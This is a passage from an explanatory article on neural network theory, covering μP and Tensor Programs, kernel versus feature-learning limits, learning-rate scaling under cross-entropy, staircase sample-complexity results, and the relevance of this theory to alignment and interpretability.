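|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $1$; $\eta/n$ | $1$; $\eta$ | $1$; $\eta n$ |
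| Hidden | $1/n$; $\eta/n$ | $1/n$; $\eta/n$ | $1/n$; $\eta$ |
| Output | $1/n$; $\eta/n$ | $1/n$; $\eta/n$ | $1/n^2$; $\eta/n$ |

The learning rates differ because neurons in different layers sum different numbers of terms. A neuron in the first hidden layer sums over the inputs, whose number stays fixed as the width $n$ grows, so its weights must each move by order 1 to change its activation by order 1. Since their gradient is of order $1/n$, they need a learning rate of order $n$.

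A neuron in a later hidden layer sums over $n$ activations. Microsoft Research explains that the initial weights are independent of these activations, so their contributions largely cancel, but the updates are correlated with the activations, so their contributions add up. Each weight therefore needs to move only by order $1/n$. The output weights start at size $1/n$ because the activations align with them during training, so their contributions also add up, and larger weights would make the output explode.

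For one hidden layer, μP is the mean-field limit in another notation. For deeper networks, Yang and Hu prove that, among the stable parametrizations in the family they study, only μP trains every layer as much as possible while the initial output weights still contribute to the change in the output. In other feature-learning parametrizations, some layers may stay frozen.

### Tensor Programs

Yang and Hu compute these limits with Tensor Programs, a technique Yang had developed in earlier papers. In the 2021 post *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features*, interstice called it the best of the candidate theories that include feature learning. Tensor Programs relies on the fact that in a very wide network, the neurons of a layer behave like independent draws from one probability distribution, even after training has started, so one can follow the distribution instead of the individual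 neurons.

The technique expresses the entire training run as a sequence of steps, each of which multiplies by a random matrix, applies a function to each neuron separately, or averages over neurons. A set of rules gives the distribution resulting from each step. A general theorem guarantees that averages in the real network converge to those calculated from the rules.

The rule for multiplication is the difficult one. When a random matrix multiplies activations that do not depend on it, the central limit theorem makes the result Gaussian. But gradient descent sends error signals backwards through the same matrix, so after one step the activations do depend on it. The rule adds a correction for this dependence, and the result is generally no longer Gaussian.

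In the small example, each neuron is a pair $(u_i,v_i)$. After any number of steps, each member of the pair is a combination of the two starting values, with the same coefficients for every neuron. After the first step, for instance, the feature is its starting value plus 0.25 times the starting value of $v_i$. Four coefficients therefore describe the whole infinitely wide network. Yang and Hu show that a μP network with one linear hidden layer behaves at infinite width exactly like a small network with specially chosen initial weights. The small network's width is the number of inputs plus the number of outputs, which is two in this example.

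The limit is much harder to compute for nonlinear networks. For example, with a quadratic activation, the rules produce polynomials whose degree grows exponentially with the number of training steps. Yang and Hu could therefore compute the limit of such networks for only a few steps, over which it agreed with simulations at widths of 1,024 and 4,096. For their experiments on real data, they used networks with a single linear hidden layer.

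### Word analogies and handwritten characters

Word2Vec is an early method for learning representations of words from text. A network receives the words surrounding a gap and learns to score which word belongs there. The hidden activations for a word then serve as its representation. To test these, Yang and Hu used analogies. The model takes the representation of "man", subtracts "woman", adds "queen" and looks for the best match among the remaining words, which should be "king". They trained on two extracts from Wikipedia, with vocabularies of 71,291 and 142,276 words:

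| Vocabulary | Width 256 | Width 1,024 | μP limit | GP and NTK limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71,291 | 41.58% | 42.56% | 43.31% | 0.0% |
| 142,276 | 54.24% | 55.69% | 56.45% | 0.0% |

The zeros for the kernel limits follow from the theory. Each word enters the network as a separate input, so random features make any two different words equally dissimilar. A kernel limit therefore does no better than random guessing, which has a 1 in 71,288 chance of being right with the smaller vocabulary. In the other columns, accuracy rises with width and approaches the μP limit from below, so feature learning in networks scaled this way does not depend on their being narrow.

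The second experiment used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. The model is given one example of each of five unfamiliar characters and must classify new drawings of them, so random guessing would be 20% accurate. Yang and Hu pretrained with a first-order version of model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), a method for finding starting weights that adapt to a new task within a few gradient steps. The output layer carries over to the new task, so the result does not follow from their theorem about replaced output layers.

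The kernel limits of the linear network reached 41.68%. A μP network with eight hidden neurons reached 64.54%. The μP limit did better than both, and it also beat the kernel limits of a ReLU network despite having no nonlinearity. A linear network can represent only linear functions, with or without feature learning, so the μP limit's advantage over the linear kernel limits must come from how pretraining changed the effect of the next few gradient steps.

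Both experiments concern tasks that depend on good representations, and both use networks far simpler than the ones people train in practice. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* thus shows that infinitely wide networks can learn useful features, but not how deep nonlinear ones do it. *Efficient Computation of Deep Nonlinear Infinite-Width Neural Networks that Learn Features* reduces the computation needed by changing the training procedure to a form of projected gradient descent. The resulting π-limit can be computed for deep nonlinear networks, and it outperformed normally trained finite networks on CIFAR-10 and Omniglot. Because it describes a modified training procedure, it is indirect evidence about ordinary training.

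### Convergence without frozen features

The NTK was attractive partly because it guarantees that training reaches zero error. Chen and colleagues recover a weaker guarantee for deep μP networks at infinite width. They prove that the features of different training examples remain linearly independent as they change, and that if training converges, it converges to a global minimum.

The second result follows from the first. Gradient descent changes the output weights by a sum of the training examples' feature vectors, each multiplied by that example's error signal (the derivative of the loss with respect to the output). At convergence this sum is zero. Because the feature vectors are linearly independent, every example's error signal must then be zero.

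The proof requires a smooth activation such as tanh, and training inputs that satisfy a mild geometric condition. Unlike the NTK theory, it does not establish that training converges.

*Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues, 2026) proves convergence at finite width, including under standard parametrization. The method adds random noise and a penalty on large weights to gradient descent. The expected loss then falls exponentially to a small floor, and the weights need not stay near their starting values. The proof still uses the tangent kernel, but the kernel can change as long as its smallest eigenvalue stays away from zero. The required width grows at least as the square of the number of training examples, which is impractical.

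### Which limit describes ordinary networks

Most people train networks with standard parametrization and one learning rate for all layers, rather than with the NTK scaling or μP. Yang and Hu prove that outputs stay finite in this setup only if the learning rate is at most of order $1/n$, and that the network is then in the kernel regime. Their result implies that networks trained this way should stop learning features as they get wider.

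In practice, the best learning rate falls more slowly with width than the theory predicts, often roughly as $1/\sqrt n$. For a network 100 times wider, the theory predicts a learning rate 100 times smaller, but one about 10 times smaller often works best. Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025) investigate why in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*.

They first rule out two explanations. One is that weight updates stop lining up with activations during long training, so outputs grow less than predicted. When they measured this alignment in transformers, it hardly depended on width, even after about 2,000 batches. The other is that training diverges at first and then stabilizes, as it can in some finite networks. In a simple linear model under standard parametrization, this effect did not allow learning rates above order $1/n$.

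Their own explanation is the loss function. With squared error, the error signal is $f-y$, so a huge output causes a huge update, which makes the next output even larger. Classifiers and language models usually train with cross-entropy loss, which first converts the outputs into probabilities. The error signal is then the predicted probability minus the correct one, which always lies between $-1$ and $1$, so the updates can remain stable even as the outputs grow without bound.

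Haas and colleagues prove that for a learning rate of order $n^{-\alpha}$, networks with at least two hidden layers have three regimes under cross-entropy:

| Learning rate | Outputs | Features after the first hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha\ge1$ | stay finite | freeze |
| $\tfrac12\le\alpha<1$ | grow as $n^{1-\alpha}$ | change by order $n^{1/2-\alpha}$ |
| $\alpha<\tfrac12$ | diverge | diverge |

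At $\alpha=\tfrac12$, the hidden layers after the first learn features at any width, but the features of the first hidden layer still freeze. Under squared error there is no middle regime, and training breaks down as soon as $\alpha$ falls below 1. These results are consistent with the dichotomy theorem, which does not cover networks whose outputs diverge.

The experiments fit this account well. Haas and colleagues trained fully connected networks up to 16,384 neurons wide and language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. With stochastic gradient descent and cross-entropy, the largest stable learning rate fell roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, and the best learning rate usually stayed close to it. In the fully connected networks with squared error, both rates fell roughly as $1/n$. The theory also predicts that cross-entropy has a bigger advantage under standard parametrization than under μP,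 where both losses allow feature learning. Eight-layer networks on two image datasets showed this pattern.

The resulting limit is strange, because a sufficiently wide network memorizes its training points with near-total confidence after a single update. But it resembles common practice more closely than the kernel limit does. Large language models also typically train with Adam, an optimizer that roughly normalizes the size of each gradient. With Adam, a learning rate of order $1/n$ is enough to keep the hidden layers changing at any width. The result that features stay fixed under standard parametrization therefore applies to plain gradient descent with squared error, or with learning rates well below those people use.

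μP has a practical use of its own. Since training behaves similarly at every sufficiently large width, developers can tune the learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one, which saves the cost of tuning the large model. In the small example, a learning rate of $0.25n$ takes the output halfway to its target whether the network has a thousand neurons or a million. Haas and colleagues caution that the exact conditions for this kind of transfer are still poorly understood. When they combined μP's learning rates with the larger output weights of standard initialization, the best learning rate on image datasets drifted with width.

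### Feature learning as a finite-width effect

In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, Daniel Roberts, Sho Yaida and Boris Hanin treat feature learning as a correction to the kernel limit. They expand a network's behaviour in powers of $1/n$, where the leading term is the kernel description and the next term includes changes in the features. In the NTK version of the small example, the slight growth of the average squared feature is such a correction. Corrections accumulate from layer to layer, so their total size depends on the ratio of depth to width. A network with 50 layers of 5,000 neurons has a ratio of 0.01. If the ratio is close to zero, the network is nearly a kernel method. As it approaches one, random differences between initializations become too large for the expansion to work.

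If feature learning is a finite-width correction, it should fade as a network of fixed depth gets wider, whereas under μP it should persist. Chen and colleagues trained three-layer networks of increasing width on CIFAR-10 and measured how far the features moved from their initial values. The features stayed close to those values under standard parametrization but kept changing substantially under μP as the networks widened. Whether feature learning fades or persists therefore depends on how the learning rate and initial weights change with width. The results of Haas and colleagues suggest that people who tune the learning rate at each width often choose values that preserve feature learning.

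## How much the missing feature learning matters for accuracy and alignment

In a comment on the 2021 post, johnswentworth argued that the kernel limits seem to capture everything important about a network's performance on its original task. If that is right, the changes training makes inside a network matter little for accuracy. Interstice replied that kernels had kept up with neural networks only on fairly simple tasks, where decent methods without neural networks already existed, and expected kernels to fall behind on harder ones.

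### Accuracy on image tasks

Interstice's main evidence was a study with gaps of 0.5 points on MNIST (a set of handwritten digits), 13 on CIFAR-10 and 18 on part of ImageNet. Samarin, Roth and Belius (2020), in *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel of Standard Finite-Width Convolutional Neural Network Architectures*, trained two well-known image networks, LeNet and AlexNet, alongside linearized versions of the same networks. These are their accuracies on test images, first at the usual width and then after widening:

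| Test | Ordinary | Linearized | Gap | Ordinary, widened | Linearized, widened | Gap, widened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (LeNet) | 99.2% | 93.2% | 6.0 | 99.4% | 98.9% | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 (LeNet) | 62.5% | 42.3% | 20.2 | 78.8% | 65.6% | 13.2 |
| Ten kinds of snake from ImageNet (AlexNet) | 53.8% | 35.2% | 18.6 | 57.0% | 39.2% | 17.8 |

The three gaps come from networks widened by very different amounts, LeNet to 60 times its usual width and AlexNet to only 4 times, which weakens Interstice's interpretation that the gap grows with the difficulty of the task. At standard width, the gap on CIFAR-10 is slightly larger than the gap on the snakes.

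The linearized networks also had trouble fitting their own training data. Linearized LeNet classified only 42.9% of its CIFAR-10 training images correctly. It has about 60,000 weights to fit 500,000 target values, ten for each of 50,000 images. So part of the accuracy gap comes from having too few random features, rather than from the features being fixed. Infinite-width kernels don't have this limit, and the best one in the 2019 comparison reached 77% on CIFAR-10, much closer to the accuracy of its corresponding network.

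In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) ran a larger comparison of finite networks with infinite-width kernels on CIFAR-10. They trained plain networks with a small learning rate and no regularization, the setting where kernel theory should apply best. They then added techniques common in practice. For the networks, they added altered copies of the training images (data augmentation), a penalty on large weights, a larger learning rate and early stopping. For the Gaussian process, they added data augmentation and a preprocessing step that reduces correlations between pixels.

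| Architecture | Plain network | NTK | Gaussian process | Network with aids | Gaussian process with aids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 47.8% | 58.1% | 58.6% | 67.4% | 62.4% |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 56.7% | 66.6% | 66.7% | 83.0% | 73.2% |
| Convolutional, pooling | 80.3% | 77.0% | 78.0% | 86.5% | 84.8% |

The kernels beat the plain networks by about 10 points in the first two rows. With the aids, the networks lead in every row, though by less than 2 points in the last.

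The kernels lead in the first row mostly because the kernel formula gives the average prediction, whereas a trained network keeps some randomness from its initial weights, which adds to its error. The gap closed when Lee and colleagues averaged the outputs of many fully connected networks, so it has little to do with features. They also found that the Gaussian process usually did at least as well as the NTK, even though it corresponds to training only the output layer. Training the hidden layers in the kernel regime therefore seems to add little accuracy.

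The middle row shows more clearly what a fixed kernel lacks. A convolutional network's shared weights should help it recognize an object that has moved, but without pooling, this sharing has no effect on the output in the kernel limits. Wide convolutional networks without pooling lost accuracy on shifted images as fast as fully connected ones, while a narrower network with a penalty on large weights kept much more of its accuracy.

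Both studies are from 2020, and their networks are tiny by current standards. The comparison was limited to small datasets partly because the kernels take so much compute. For the pooled architecture, computing one kernel on CIFAR-10 typically took about 1,200 GPU-hours.

### Targets that fixed features learn slowly

Benchmark results reflect width, optimization and random variation as well as the effect of fixed features. Mathematicians can separate these effects by choosing a target function and counting how many examples each method needs to learn it.

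Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, consider inputs of $d$ numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$ at random. The target depends on only three of them, and the learner does not know which:

$$y=z_1+z_1z_2+z_1z_2z_3.$$

Any method that fits a linear combination of fixed features, including the NTK and the Gaussian process, needs at least on the order of $d^3$ examples. A two-layer network trained in the mean-field regime needs only on the order of $d$.

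The fixed features have to work equally well whichever three inputs the target depends on. With 100 inputs there are 161,700 possible three-way products, and a kernel that weights them all equally must spread its capacity over all of them.

A network that changes its features can find the relevant inputs one at a time. Suppose a hidden neuron starts with weights near zero. The gradient for its weight on input $j$ is proportional to the average of $y\,\sigma'(w\cdot x)\,x_j$. At first $\sigma'$ is nearly constant, so the gradient depends on the average of $y\,x_j$, which is 1 for $z_1$ and zero for every other input. The weight on $z_1$ therefore grows first. Once it has reached some value $w_1$,

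$$\sigma'(w\cdot x)\approx\sigma'(0)+\sigma''(0)\,w_1z_1,$$

and the gradient for $z_2$ now includes the average of $y\,z_1z_2$, which is also 1. When both weights have grown, the same thing happens for $z_3$. Each term of the target makes the next one detectable, hence the name "staircase".

This route does not work for the target $z_1z_2z_3$ alone, because none of the three inputs correlates with the output on its own. Abbe and colleagues prove that the network cannot learn this function with on the order of $d$ examples. More generally, the network can learn a target with that many examples only if the target's terms can be ordered so that each introduces at most one new input. This condition is also sufficient, apart from some rare exceptions.

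*Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* (Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi, 2022) proves a similar separation for polynomials of degree $p$ in $d$ Gaussian inputs that depend on only $r$ directions. Kernels need on the order of $d^p$ examples, whereas gradient descent needs about $d^2r+dr^p$. For 1,000 inputs, two relevant directions and degree four, kernels need a trillion examples and gradient descent roughly two million, ignoring constants. The hidden layer has then learned the relevant directions, so a second task that depends on them needs only about $r^p$ examples, or 16 up to a constant, a kind of transfer that is impossible in the NTK limit.

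The result requires that all $r$ directions be recoverable from the target's average matrix of second derivatives. It also assumes an artificial training procedure, in which the hidden layer takes a single large gradient step and then only the output layer is trained.

These theorems also help explain why kernels do fairly well on images. As *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) summarizes, a fully connected network in the kernel regime can learn at most a polynomial approximation of degree $\ell$ from about $d^\ell$ examples when the inputs have no preferred direction. Feature learning is one way past this limit. Another is to build structure such as locality and weight sharing into the architecture, as convolutional kernels with pooling do. Pixels are also strongly correlated, unlike the inputs in the theorems, so the sample counts do not apply directly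 to photographs.

### Optimizers and the quality of features

Sernau (2024) argues in *Infinite Width Models That Work* that feature learning matters less than people think. An infinitely wide layer of random neurons already contains every feature that the architecture can compute. Doubling the output weight on a feature has the same effect as training that makes the feature twice as common. A network with frozen features can therefore represent anything that feature learning could produce.

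Sernau's alternative explanation is the optimizer. The standard NTK describes plain gradient descent, but people mostly train with Adam, which keeps a running average of past gradients. Sernau derives a kernel limit for a close variant of Adam and tests it in a small six-layer language model by replacing the fully connected blocks with various substitutes. The standard NTK did worse than an ordinary block with its first layer frozen, while the Adam-like kernel closely tracked the frozen block.

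The experiment shows that a kernel and a network can differ in accuracy for reasons unrelated to features. It does not close the gap that feature learning might explain, because the frozen block does not learn features either. Sernau expects the Adam-like limit to match the unfrozen block at infinite width but leaves the test to future work.

The theoretical argument has a similar weakness. It shows that suitable output weights exist, while the staircase theorem is about how many examples are needed to find them. The random features include the right three-way product, but $d$ examples are too few for a kernel method to identify which of the 161,700 products to amplify. A better optimizer should not remove this limit, because Sernau's predictor is still a sum of fixed kernel comparisons with the training examples.

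Göring, London and colleagues (2025) make a different criticism, of theories that do include feature learning, in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*. They distinguish the strength of feature learning, meaning how much the representations change, from the quality of the features. They measure quality by how much lower the network's error on new data is than that of its own NTK. On staircase functions, the network's error is far below the kernel's after about 1,000 training examples, while on CIFAR-10 the two errors stay close until about 10,000.

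Göring and colleagues then trained networks on correct labels and on randomly shuffled ones. Features learned from shuffled labels cannot help on new data, so a measure of feature quality should separate the two cases. The change in the NTK during training did not separate them for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. It seemed to do so on staircase functions, but the difference disappeared when they multiplied the network's output by 100, which hardly affected its error on new data. A measure based on the last layer's feature kernel also failed. A third measure, which estimates how much of a layer each feature occupies, gave a clearer pattern in the first layer but was sensitive to the same rescaling.

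Göring and colleagues object that existing theories cannot distinguish useful changes in activations from useless ones. This criticism also applies to Yang and Hu's definition, which requires only that activations change. It does not suggest that features are unimportant, since Göring and colleagues attribute the networks' advantage on staircase functions to learned features.

Theoretical work also suggests that more feature learning is not always better. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) finds that, in a model of these networks, more feature learning makes predictions more accurate on average over possible training sets, but also more sensitive to which training set is used. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that networks trained between the kernel regime and full feature learning can generalize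 best, depending on the task. A fixed kernel can be good enough when it suits the task. When it does not, letting the kernel change can greatly reduce the data needed, according to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026).

### Which functions training favours

Many functions fit a given training set, and arguments about AI alignment often depend on which of them training will find. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) propose in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) finds each function about as often as one would by drawing random weights and keeping only the networks that fit the data. If so, the preference for some functions over others comes mainly from the architecture, and the optimizer contributes little.

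In their main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons learned to tell even from odd digits using 10,000 MNIST images. They defined a "function" as one labelling of 100 test images, which allows about $10^{30}$ functions. They trained a million networks and counted how often each labelling appeared. A few tens of labellings accounted for 90% of the probability, both for SGD and for random sampling, and the two methods usually gave a labelling probabilities within a factor of ten of each other. Results were similar with other optimizers, and on pictures of clothing and film reviews.

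However, Mingard and colleagues estimated the sampling probabilities from the Gaussian-process limit instead of sampling random networks, so the experiment compares trained networks with a model that has fixed features. The two agree well in classifying digits as even or odd, with average errors of 1.88% and 1.61%.

This is why interstice doubted that the result would extend to complex tasks, where kernels tend to perform worse than neural networks. The staircase theorem gives a case where the resemblance must fail, because a mean-field network can learn the target from far fewer examples than a Gaussian process needs.

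The defender of the sampling view conjectured that feature learning mainly lets a network be narrow, and does not itself make the network favour better functions. Interstice saw no reason why a very wide network with a trained output layer, a narrow network found by random sampling and a narrow network trained by SGD should all favour the same functions. The staircase theorem counts against this conjecture as a general rule, since even a very wide network needs far fewer examples when its features can change.

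The sampling result has a further limit even if it holds. Interstice separated two claims:

- every function with a large volume in parameter space (one that many settings of the weights produce) is simple;
- every simple function has a large volume.

$P(f)$ is the probability that random weights produce the function $f$, and $K(f)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $f$. Up to constant factors, the first claim is $P(f)\lesssim2^{-K(f)}$ and the second is $P(f)\gtrsim2^{-K(f)}$.

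The first claim, that probable functions have short descriptions, is easy to prove and holds for almost any system, even one that could learn only linear functions. Given a program that computes the probabilities, one can assign each function $f$ a code of about $-\log_2P(f)$ bits, so more probable functions get shorter codes. This is the claim that Mingard and colleagues have mathematical support for.

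A full simplicity prior also requires the second claim. Suppose a learner starts with a weight on every function, always predicts what the weighted majority predicts, and discards the functions that turn out wrong. Each mistake removes at least half of the remaining weight, so if the true function started with weight $P(f)$, the learner makes at most $\log_2(1/P(f))$ mistakes. Under the second claim, this bound is about $K(f)$. Without that claim, a simple function might start with so little weight that the bound is too large to be useful.

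Interstice suspected that the kernel limits fail the second claim but had no proof. Kernels can approximate any function of a fixed number of inputs, so the question is how much data they need. Products of three inputs support the suspicion. The function $z_1z_2z_3$ is very simple, since choosing three inputs out of 100 takes about 17 bits, but fixed features need on the order of $d^3$ examples to learn it. Feature learning does not fully solve the problem, because gradient descent also cannot learn this product with only on the order of $d$ examples. Gradient descent tends to learn functions that it can build up in stages, and these are not always the ones with the shortest programs.

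For alignment, the first claim would support a prediction that a trained system computes something fairly simple, but not a prediction that it will acquire a particular goal, good or bad, because that goal is simple.

### What alignment researchers could use

Lawrence Chan revised a sceptical view of deep learning theory in the 2026 LessWrong post *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. Chan calls the kernel work beautiful but "definitely not how neural networks learn", and says the mean-field and Tensor Programs work has made cumulative progress and predictions that held up in practice. The clearest success is μP. A commenter objected that choosing parameters to keep activations stable would not lead to any deep understanding relevant to safety. Chan agreed that μP by itself is not relevant to safety, except perhaps in discouraging people from using the NTK as their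 toy model. Chan also thinks a theory of which features networks learn is still far from established.

Simon and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that governments will probably need to regulate AI, which is hard when nobody can clearly describe the technology. A theory of training could identify the quantities that matter. They also expect it to support mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what algorithms a trained network uses by studying its internals. They compare interpretability to biology and their own programme to physics. These expectations are for a mature theory, which does not yet exist.

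A theory with frozen features cannot play this role. Researchers including Kenneth Li and Neel Nanda studied a language model trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. They found that its activations represent the state of the board, and that changing this representation changes the moves it predicts. In the NTK limit, training on Othello would leave the feature kernel unchanged, so a linear probe, which uses regression to try to read the board from the activations, would do no better after training than before. The theory could describe how the model's predictions improve, but the model would have no learned representation for an interpretability researcher to explain.

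Limits in which features change remove this obstacle, but other difficulties may remain. In a LessWrong discussion of the Othello result, one commenter pointed out that these theories treat the neurons in a layer as independent draws from one distribution. Independent draws cannot guarantee the coordination between particular neurons that some circuits need, such as having at most two neurons in a layer active at once. Another commenter replied that a probe could still recover the board if training made neurons that detect it common enough in the distribution. Neither was sure whether Tensor Programs requires the neurons to be independent.

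Another suggestion from the same discussion was to use the NTK as a baseline without feature learning. If a network classifies some examples correctly and its NTK does not, those examples are a good place to look for features the network had to learn.
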